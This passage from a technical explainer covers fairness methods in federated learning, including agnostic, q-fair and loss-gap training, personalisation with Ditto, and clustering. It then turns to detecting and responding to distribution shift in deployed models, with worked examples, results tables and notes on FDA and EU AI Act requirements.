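Mohri and colleagues compared agnostic training with ordinary training on three tasks. For the language model, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Task | Worst group | Ordinary | Agnostic | Overall, ordinary | Overall, agnostic |
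|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (accuracy) | People with doctorates | 69.6% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| Clothing (accuracy) | Shirts | 71.2% | 74.5% | 81.8% | 82.3% |
| Next word (perplexity) | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 | 68.2 | 80.0 |

The language model's gain on documents was expensive, because perplexity on film dialogue, the other kind of text, rose from 62.5 to 78.5.

These tests had two or three groups rather than thousands of phones. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the method's guarantee for new data depends on the client with the fewest examples, and a phone typically has only a few hundred. Mohri and colleagues themselves advise against treating each of many small clients as a separate group and suggest larger groups, such as people with the same native language or text typed in the same app.

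### Choosing how much the worst clients count

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, proposed q-fair federated learning, which lets the developer choose a point between the average and the worst client:

$$\min_w\ \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\,F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

The weights $p_k$ are now fixed. The gradient of each term is $p_k F_k^q\,\nabla F_k$, so with $q=1$ a client whose loss is twice as high counts twice as much. Its weight falls again as its loss falls. In the ten-client example, the results are:

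| $q$ | Shared estimate | Typical client's error | Odd client's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 81.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10.5 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 30.2 | 21.3 |
| Very large (minimax) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

With real models, the cost can be much smaller. Li and colleagues report these accuracies on four federated datasets, with the worst 10% of devices in the middle columns:

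| Dataset | $q$ | Worst 10%, ordinary | Worst 10%, q-fair | Average, ordinary | Average, q-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 18.8% | 31.1% | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 43.0% | 69.9% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 15.9% | 23.0% | 65.1% | 66.5% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 0.001 | 39.7% | 42.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% |

The vehicle result is impressive because the best 10% of devices lost less than two points, but the Shakespeare gain is within the variation between runs. The useful value of $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5 across tasks, so a developer can't copy it from another task. Li and colleagues suggest training models with several values and letting each device pick the one that does best on its own validation data.

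They also found that giving every device equal weight often made training accuracy more even across devices than q-fair training did, but test accuracy less even. They suggest that fixed equal weights make the model overfit to devices with very few examples, whereas q-fair training stops emphasising a device once its loss is small.

On two of the small datasets from the agnostic experiments, q-fair training achieved higher worst-group accuracy than agnostic training, with up to 74.4% against 73.0% for people with doctorates and 74.7% against 71.4% for shirts. This is surprising because the two objectives coincide when $q$ is large enough. The agnostic results varied by two to four points between runs, so the difference may come from how well each algorithm trains. The q-fair model that improved on shirts was less accurate than ordinary training on pullovers (77.9% against 84.5%) and T-shirts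 (78.7% against 85.9%).

The objective is adapted from α-fairness, a family of rules for sharing capacity in communication networks. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that the objective leaves out an important member of that family, proportional fairness. This rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the clients' benefits, so doubling one client's benefit counts the same however large it was to begin with.

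### When equal loss is the wrong target

Mohri and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail the worst client even with unlimited data. Their example also shows what is wrong with equalising losses. In keyboard terms, suppose that after "see you at the", client A always types "office", while client B types "office" half the time and "gym" the other half. The shared model has to give both clients the same probabilities. The lowest log loss it could reach is 0 if it served only A, and 0.69 if it served only B.

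| Training target | Probability of "office" | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 75% | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Lowest worst loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equal distance from each client's best | 80% | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

Minimax more than doubles A's loss to save B 0.14, and most of B's loss is noise.

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) proposes the target in the last row. A client's loss gap is $r_k = F_k(w) - F_k^*$, where $F_k^*$ is the lowest loss that any model of the same type could reach on that client's data. The paper's algorithm, EAGLE, minimises the average loss plus $\gamma$ times the variance of the gaps.

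One objection is that B, which already had the higher loss, ends up worse off than under ordinary training. A hospital that cares about missed diagnoses may not accept this result as fair just because its patients are hard to diagnose. Loss gaps make more sense as a way to share the benefits of joining, because they compare each client's loss with the loss it could have had without compromising with the others.

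Equal gaps can also come from harming the clients that do well. With $K$ clients, EAGLE multiplies client $k$'s gradient by

$$1+\frac{4\gamma}{K-1}\sum_{k'\neq k}(r_k-r_{k'})$$

If two clients have gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, the multipliers are −0.6 and 2.6. Because the first multiplier is negative, training optimizes for a higher loss on the first client.

This levelling down occurred in an experiment where five clients held different shares of ambiguous handwritten digits. A mild penalty improved average accuracy from 88.9% to 89.7% and slightly reduced the largest gap. A penalty ten times as strong made the gaps almost equal, but accuracy fell to 81.8% and every client had a higher validation loss than with its own local model. In another experiment, with ten clients and very uneven data, the best setting cut the largest gap from 0.106 to 0.073. The reported spreads were 0.170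 and 0.123, so that improvement could be noise.

$F_k^*$ is unknown, so Erraji and colleagues estimate it by training a model on each client's data and measuring that model's loss on held-out examples. A client with few examples gets a poor local model, which makes its estimated best loss too high and its gap too small. EAGLE could therefore neglect the clients that most need help. It also requires every client to be available throughout training, which is more practical for a few hospitals than for millions of phones.

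### Clients that are often offline

In *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation*, Behfar and Mortier (2026) argue that fairness should cover the whole of training. They add up the reductions in a client's loss over the rounds it takes part in, then divide by the share of rounds in which it is available. A phone that is available 10% of the time and whose loss falls by 0.2 in total scores 2, as does a phone that is available 80% of the time and whose loss falls by 1.6. The measure treats the two phones as equal, although the second gained eight times as much, because it corrects for the server's choices but not for the time a phone spends offline.

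To even out the scores, the server favours clients that are rarely available, but it can't select a client more often than that client is available. In the trace of real phones that Behfar and Mortier used, 213 of 1,000 were available less than 5% of the time, so no selection rule could include each of those phones in 10% of rounds.

On 100 simulated clients, each with two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, their method had an average accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 60.1% for q-fair training. The standard deviation of the scores divided by the mean was 0.28 for their method and 0.64 for q-fair training. Their method's ratio fell to 0.19 when the server credited absent clients with estimated gains, but the credits didn't affect training or accuracy.

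I would treat these numbers cautiously because they come from one dataset and two of the measures are inconsistent. For q-fair training, a relative spread of 0.64 implies a score of 0.71 on Jain's index, which equals 1 when everyone benefits equally, but Behfar and Mortier report 0.42.

### Mixing local and shared models

All of these methods still give every client the same model. Personalisation removes that constraint. Suppose each of the ten clients has only two examples, so a local estimate has an error of 50. The odd client does badly with either estimate, but it can combine them. If it puts a weight $\alpha$ on its local estimate and $1-\alpha$ on the shared one, its error is

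$$50\,\alpha^2 + 81\,(1-\alpha)^2$$

The best weight on the local estimate is 81/131, or about 62%, which lowers the error to 31. A typical client should put only 2% on its local estimate, because using 62% would raise its error from 1 to 19.

The weight should therefore depend on whether a client is odd, but two examples are too few to tell, because about a quarter of typical clients would have a local average closer to 10 than to 0. If the odd client can't be identified, the best single weight to give every client's local estimate is 15%. This lowers the average error from 9 to 7.6 but leaves the odd client's error at 59. With 20 examples, putting 94% of the weight on the odd client's local estimate would give it an error of 4.7.

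For neural networks, the client can average the two models' predictions instead of averaging two numbers. Mohri and colleagues suggest doing this with an agnostic shared model and a local model.

Fine-tuning continues to train the shared model on the client's data, which gives a similar compromise. In the example, suppose each gradient step moves the estimate 10% of the remaining distance towards the local average. After nine steps, the local average has 61% of the weight, which is almost ideal for the odd client. After a hundred steps, the shared estimate has almost no weight, and the error is back to 50. For a typical client, even one step gives a worse estimate than the shared one.

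Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, add a penalty that keeps the personal model $v_k$ close to the shared model $w$:

$$\min_{v_k}\ F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k-w\rVert^2$$

With $\lambda=0$ the client trains alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it uses the shared model. Each client trains both models but sends the server only its update to the shared one, so Ditto needs no more communication than ordinary federated learning. The client must, however, store its personal model between rounds.

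For estimating a mean with half the squared error as the loss, Ditto puts a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ on the local average. When the clients' true means follow a bell curve and there are no attackers, the best value is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of examples within a client, $n$ is the number of examples and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true means. In the ten-client example, $\lambda^*$ is 100/(2 × 9), or 5.6, which gives the same 15% weight as before. The formula is right for a client that doesn't know whether it is odd. A client that knew it was the odd one would use 0.62.

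Under the bell-curve assumption, the same $\lambda$ also makes errors as even as Ditto can make them. This isn't true for the ten clients. Giving every client a 62% weight would produce errors of 19 and 31, which are far more even than 1.9 and 59, but would raise the average error to 20.

### How much personalisation helps

The Ditto experiments compared several methods on handwritten characters (FEMNIST) and the CelebA photographs. The figures are average accuracy across devices, with the standard deviation between devices in brackets.

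| Method | FEMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 62.8% (15) | 69.2% (27) |
| Shared model only | 80.4% (11) | 91.1% (19) |
| Fine-tuning | 81.5% (9) | 91.2% (18) |
| Mixture (APFL) | 81.1% (11) | 91.1% (17) |
| Mixture (mapper) | 79.2% (12) | 77.3% (25) |
| Ditto | 83.6% (10) | 91.4% (18) |

Sharing a model added about 20 points over training alone on both datasets, and personalising the shared model added at most about three more. On CelebA personalising added almost nothing, and one of the mixtures did much worse than the shared model alone. The researchers tuned the learning rate for federated averaging and reused it for nearly all the other methods, which may have worsened some of their results.

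On FEMNIST, personalisation gave higher accuracy than fair training of a single model, and accuracy varied less between devices. The personalisation method Ditto had an accuracy of 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between devices, compared with 80.9% and 11 points for TERM, an improved version of q-fair training.

The difference was larger when some clients had corrupted data. Fair training also gives extra weight to clients whose loss is high only because their labels are wrong. When 20% of devices had random labels, TERM's accuracy on the other devices fell to 63.6%, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary shared model and 80.2% for Ditto.

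### Grouping similar clients

Clustering trains one model for each group of similar clients. In a common version, the server sends out several models, and each client trains the one with the lowest loss on its own data. The server then averages updates within each group.

Clustering helps when unusual clients resemble each other, but a client unlike all the others gains nothing from it. Suppose there are 100 clients with two examples each, and ten of them have a mean of 10. If those ten pooled their examples, their estimate would have an error of 5, compared with 31 for one of them using the best mixture.

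The main difficulty is again telling clients apart. If each client joined the cluster around 0 or 10, whichever was closer to its local average, the cluster around 10 would contain about 22 typical clients and 8 odd ones. If each client had 20 examples, that cluster would contain about one typical client and all ten odd ones. Grouping clients by something already known, such as native language, avoids these errors if that attribute reflects how their data differ.

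### Too few examples to choose or test

A client can overfit both when it trains a personal model and when it chooses $\lambda$, which controls how personal that model is. In the Ditto experiments, devices with fewer than four validation examples used a fixed $\lambda$ because they had too little data to choose one, while devices with more than five chose from three values. With six examples, one lucky prediction changes measured accuracy by 17 points, so the choice is often close to random.

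Small test sets also make it hard to count which clients gained and which lost. Suppose personalisation corrects 10% of each client's predictions and spoils another 10%, so no client's true accuracy changes. If each client has ten test examples, about 35% of clients will appear to gain and another 35% will appear to lose, purely from noise. The count is informative only when compared with what chance would produce, or when clients have far more test data.

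A local test set can also miss a loss of accuracy on rare cases. Erraji and colleagues point out that clients often join federated training to do better on cases they rarely see themselves. A hospital that fine-tunes the shared model on its usual patients may lose that benefit, and if a disease appears in 1% of its 200 test scans, the hospital has only two scans on which to detect the loss.

### Clients that never joined

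Fair training offers no guarantee to someone whose data differ from every training client's. Personalisation can help that person later if their device has labelled data. A phone keyboard gets labels automatically, because the user types the next word. A new hospital has to pay radiologists to label its scans, and has only the shared model until they do.

Yuan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model for both participants and non-participants, then measuring the participation gap again. If the gap closes, fine-tuning on the non-participants' own data made up for their absence from training. The researchers also recommend tracking the gap during training. On the Shakespeare and StackOverflow tasks it grew over time, a sign that the model was overfitting the clients that took part.

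### Privacy noise and rare clients

Differential privacy keeps the shared model nearly the same whether or not any one client took part, so the model can't learn a way of writing that only one person uses.

Small groups have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the server limits each client's update to a length of 1, adds the updates together and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. A habit shared by 1,000 clients can contribute up to 1,000 to the total, which is a hundred times the noise, while one shared by five clients can contribute at most 5, or half the noise. More rounds help average out the noise, but each round weakens the privacy guarantee.

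Fair training makes this conflict worse. If the server gives five times the weight to a client on which the model performs poorly, and then shrinks that client's update, the shrinking can cancel the extra weight. If the server applies the weight after shrinking, the client has five times the influence, and the server must add five times the noise to give the same privacy protection. Methods such as q-fair training and EAGLE also use information about each client's loss, which needs protection too.

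Personalisation avoids part of the problem, because a personal model that stays on the phone needs no noise. According to the Ditto paper, the method uses the same privacy budget as ordinary training with the same noise and number of rounds. A rare client can therefore recover much of what the noise removed if it has plenty of data, but two examples would be too few.

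## Detecting shift after deployment

The labels that would reveal a deployed model's loss of accuracy often arrive late or never. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that labels are expensive in health care and that some models predict events well in the future. Operators therefore watch the model's inputs and predictions, which they can see immediately.

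### Tests on inputs and predictions

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one number at a time, such as a patient's age. If $F(z)$ is the share of values at or below $z$, the test statistic is the largest difference between the two sets:

$$Z=\sup_z\big|F_{\text{train}}(z)-F_{\text{deploy}}(z)\big|$$

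If 30% of training patients and 45% of deployment patients are 40 or younger, $Z$ is at least 0.15. When each example consists of $K$ numbers, the operator can test each number separately and divide the significance level by $K$. With ten numbers and an overall level of 5%, the alarm goes off if any single test has a p-value of 0.5% or less.

An image has thousands of pixels, so Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, reduced each image to a few numbers before testing for shift. They compared several ways of doing this on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with simulated shifts such as added noise, rotation and the removal of images from one class. The best method overall ran KS tests on a trained classifier's class probabilities, which a deployed model already produces. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 deployment images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

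With 1,000 images, the method detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. It also detected 84% of shifts that altered every image but only 54% of those that altered a tenth of the images. A change confined to a small group likewise affects only a fraction of the data, so a test on the whole population can easily miss it.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

A model can stay accurate when its inputs change. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on objects photographed from one side and evaluated it on the same objects photographed from the other side. Their shift-detection tests detected the change, but the classifier was no less accurate. The tests also detected a shift between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had treated as i.i.d. for years. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further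 to the right, which makes no practical difference.

*WATCH* (2025) reports a similar false alarm on medical spending data. The model predicted a range for each person, and at least 90% of the ranges were supposed to contain the true value. After the shift, a larger share of the ranges contained it, but a standard monitor raised an alarm.

A busy service can get a highly significant result from a trivial change, because statistical tests detect smaller differences as the amount of data grows. With 1,000 examples in each set, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is about 0.061, but with 100,000 in each, a gap of about 0.006 is enough.

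Accuracy can also collapse without triggering an alarm, because tests on inputs and predictions can't detect a pure concept shift, such as a new definition of pneumonia. In less extreme cases, drift signals and accuracy may not change together. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites work by Kore and colleagues that found this mismatch in a large series of real-world chest X-rays.

Repeated testing adds alarms that come from chance alone. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring with five common detectors and found frequent false alarms from the population stability index when batches had fewer than about 200 examples. This index divides a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share in training, $p_b$, with its share in deployment, $q_b$:

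$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b (p_b-q_b)\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b}$$

Data in small batches falls unevenly across the bins by chance, even when nothing has changed. With ten equal bins, a very large training set and the common alarm level of 0.1, a batch of 100 gives a false alarm about 35% of the time, and a batch of 200 about 2% of the time.

An alarm tied to a model's risk avoids flagging harmless shifts. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets the threshold for harm at the model's risk under normal conditions plus a tolerance. If the normal error rate is 8% and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, only evidence of an average error above 10% counts as harm, however much the inputs change.

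Measuring risk requires some labels, but a few well-chosen ones may be enough. Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to distinguish training images from deployment images, then have someone label the images it most confidently assigns to deployment. If the original model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But the chosen images are the least typical, so accuracy on them may be lower than accuracy in deployment as a whole.

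### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy with no deployment labels at all. Their method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), has three steps:

1. Score the model's confidence on every example in a labelled validation set from the training distribution. The score can be the highest class probability or a measure of how concentrated the probabilities are.
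2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of examples scoring at least $t$ equals the model's accuracy on that set.
3. Count the share of unlabelled deployment examples that score at least $t$. That share is the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the model classifies 920 of 1,000 validation X-rays correctly, and 920 of the 1,000 have a confidence of at least 0.71. If 840 of 1,000 X-rays at a new hospital reach 0.71, the model's estimated accuracy there is 84%.

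The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If 50 of the 920 confident answers are wrong, then 50 of the 80 doubtful answers must be right, and the two kinds of mistake cancel in the accuracy estimate. ATC assumes that they still cancel after deployment.

The unlabelled data do not guarantee this. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the model, accuracy can be determined only if the data and the assumptions about the shift together determine $P(Y\mid X)$ in deployment. In the earlier screening example, the same unlabelled data fitted two kinds of shift. The test's accuracy is 90% under label shift and 93.5% under covariate shift, so no method can be right in both cases.

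ATC still did well in many experiments. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points, after calibration on validation data. The simpler method in the middle column uses the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy.

| Test data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, natural shifts | 6.9 | 2.9 |
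| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic comments (WILDS) | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Living things, familiar subclasses | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subclasses | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subclasses | 29.9 | 18.3 |

(The text of the paper gives a range of 0.4 to 5.8 points for datasets that include WILDS, which doesn't fit its own figure for toxic comments.)

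The errors are largest in the last two rows, where the deployment images belong to subclasses that were absent from training. Operators most need a reliable estimate in such cases, as when a hospital starts to see a kind of patient it has never treated before. With an estimate that is off by 18 points on average, they can't tell whether the model is safe to use on the new subclasses.

Suppose a bird classifier gives each bird a shape score, spread evenly between 0 and 10, that counts towards the right answer. The background adds 2 if it matches the bird and subtracts 2 if it doesn't, and the classifier is right when the total is positive. It is wrong only when the background doesn't match and the shape score is below 2. If 10% of training images have a mismatched background, the classifier gets a fifth of those wrong, so its error rate on the training images is 2%.

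ATC sets the threshold at a total of 1 or −1. The only birds with totals closer to zero have a mismatched background and a shape score between 1 and 3, and they also make up 2% of images. If mismatched backgrounds rise to half of all images, the true error and the estimate both rise to 10%.

Suppose deployment images are also blurrier, so shape scores run only from 0 to 2.5. The classifier errs on 80% of the mismatched birds, but only 60% of them fall below the confidence threshold. True accuracy is 60%, but ATC estimates 70%. Garg and colleagues note that ATC can overestimate accuracy when a useful feature covers a narrower range in deployment.

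### Replaying the shift on labelled data

ATC relies on the model's confidence, which a broken data pipeline can distort. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce the current conditions on older examples whose labels are known. Their method handles population changes and pipeline faults together:

1. Take labelled examples from a period when the model worked acceptably.
2. Reproduce each fault that the system's logs reveal. If a table join now fails for 25% of users, blank out the joined columns for a random 25% of the old examples, and fill the gaps as the live software does.
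3. Reweight the old examples so that the columns unaffected by the faults have the same distribution as they do now.
4. Run the model on the altered examples and compare its predictions with the known labels.

Running the test again without one of the faults gives an estimate of how much its repair would help.

They tested the method on public datasets with real differences between populations and added simulated faults. When the fault was missing data, the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, were:

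| Method | Twelve benchmark tables | Music subscriptions | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Assume only the records changed | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Replay both changes | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Replay usually gave the lowest error for other faults and measures too. An exception was the F1 score on loans with missing data, where assuming no change gave an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for replay.

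In a twelve-week simulation with the music subscriptions, the size of a fault was a poor guide to which repair an operator should make first. Labels arrived after 37 days, and several faults overlapped. In week 6, a join failed for many users, but repairing it would have helped little. A less conspicuous change in payment codes did the most damage. In week 12, restoring an outdated table of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score.

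The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. In the main tests, the researchers assumed that the operator had already identified every fault. Errors grew when some faults went unidentified, which is likely in a real system. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on real incidents.

### Tracing a loss to a group

Once labels arrive, an operator can look for which subgroups account for a fall in average accuracy. SHIFT, a framework from Singh, Xia and colleagues' *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025), first tests whether any subgroup has an unacceptable drop in performance, then looks for the variables that explain it. It needs labelled examples from both training and deployment.

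With $r_T(x)$ and $r_D(x)$ again standing for the expected loss at input $x$ under the training and deployment label relations, the increase in risk for a subgroup $A$ has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[r_D-r_T\mid A]}_{\text{label relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[r_T\mid A]-\mathbb{E}_T[r_T\mid A]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

The operator chooses the smallest subgroup that matters, such as 5% of the population, and the largest acceptable increase, such as 5 points. The framework then works in stages:

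1. On one part of the data, train models to predict the loss at each input in both settings, and use them to propose a subgroup with a large increase.
2. On the rest of the data, test whether that subgroup's loss really rose by more than the tolerance. There are separate tests for the two parts of the formula.
3. If either test finds a problem, check which variables could explain it. For each candidate set, test whether a shift in those variables alone would account for the increase in every subgroup, to within the tolerance.

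Using separate data for the second stage avoids the bias that comes from finding and measuring the worst group on the same sample. The third stage keeps every explanation that the data don't rule out, so a small dataset may leave many candidates. Someone who knows the system has to check them.

The tests can also miss a real drop in performance. In a simulation with 8,000 examples from each setting, the relation between inputs and labels changed in a small subgroup. SHIFT detected this change 56% of the time, while two standard methods detected it 26% and 6% of the time.

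Singh and colleagues also tested SHIFT on two real datasets. In one, a model that predicted public health insurance coverage lost 13.7 points of accuracy when they moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana data, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and identified demographic variables as a possible explanation.

In the second study, a model that predicted unplanned readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but in a subgroup with 42% of the new hospital's patients it fell by 15.4. The number of emergency department visits ranked as the top explanation for both parts of the loss. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable from their records differently. After the researchers corrected it, the loss from changed inputs was no longer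 statistically significant in any subgroup, so retraining would have been the wrong first step.

Before labels arrive, an operator can trace why a model's predictions have changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) divides a change in the average prediction among subgroups whose shares of the data have changed. On breast cancer records, the predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25.3 points from the first cases to later ones, mostly because more of the later cases had a value of 2 or less for "normal nucleoli", a feature that describes structures inside the cell nucleus. This explains why the predictions changed, but not whether they became more or less accurate.

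### Choosing a response

If the data pipeline is working, an operator has several options:

| Response | Deployment labels needed | When it can help | Risk for a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a sample from the group | Yes | The operator suspects a loss but can't confirm it | A small sample misses a moderate loss |
| Recalibrate | Usually | Probabilities are too high or too low | One correction hides opposite errors in two groups |
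| Retrain | Usually | The label relation has changed | Average accuracy rises while the group's falls |
| Adapt at test time | No | Inputs look different but most predictions are still right | Wrong predictions become more confident |
| Abstain | Only to check the rule | Errors are concentrated in recognisable cases | The group gets fewer answers |
| Withdraw the model | Only to justify the decision | The alternative is better | People whom the model served well lose it |

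Recalibrating a model on everyone together can leave its scores badly wrong for each group. In the earlier group-blind example, a score of 50% meant a 70% chance of illness in one group and 21% in the other. The score was correct on average, so this recalibration would not change it. The operator would need labels from each group to correct each group's scores.

The insurance study gives the clearest evidence that retraining can help some people and harm others. Singh and colleagues compared the AUCs from two approaches, retraining the model for everyone and limiting the update to the subgroup and demographic variables that SHIFT had identified.

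| Model | Everyone | Subgroup where the original did badly | Subgroup where retraining did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.692 | 0.590 | Not reported |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 | 0.418 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.677 | 0.664 |

Both updates helped the subgroup on which the original model had performed poorly. For the subgroup in the last column, the model was no better than guessing after full retraining. That subgroup seems to have been small, since the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.246 to 0.592 after full retraining and 0.468 to 0.836 after the targeted update. Singh and colleagues report that full retraining reduced performance for this subgroup, but the size of the drop is unknown without the original model's AUC.

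Test-time adaptation changes the model as it processes unlabelled examples. A common version adjusts the parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more certain. For example, a prediction that a patient is 60% likely to be healthy and 40% likely to be ill might change to 70% and 30%. This is useful if the leading answer is usually right, but if a shift has made it usually wrong for one group, adaptation makes the model more confident in its errors. *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism in image classification, where lowering entropy increases confidence in the wrong class when features that two classes share fit that class better. Taking a majority vote over altered copies of the image doesn't help, because every copy has the same bias.

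Abstention reduces errors, but the model covers fewer cases. In the earlier hospital example, where the model did worse on portable scans, it missed 12% of disease in the first group and 20% in the second. If it abstained on portable scans, it would miss 10% in both groups on the remaining scans. But half of the second group's scans would get no prediction, compared with a tenth of the first group's.

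Whether to withdraw the model depends on what replaces it. If doctors working alone at that hospital missed 15% of disease in both groups, withdrawal would help the second group and harm the first. The hospital would miss less disease overall if it used the model only for the first group, though it might have legal or ethical reasons not to.

### What regulators require

Makers of medical devices can't always update a model as soon as they find a fault, because some changes need a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets them agree on changes with the agency in advance. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a maker with such a plan can make the changes it covers without a new application each time. The plan must describe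 the changes and how the maker will assess them, so it could, for example, require an accuracy test for each patient group before every update. The FDA document is guidance, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The EU AI Act does create binding duties. Providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is meant for, and must monitor its performance after it goes on the market. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates:

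- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices

The amendment also revised the monitoring requirements and gave providers more room to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The second change matters for subgroup gaps because a provider with no record of its users' ethnicity, for example, can't measure accuracy separately for each ethnic group.
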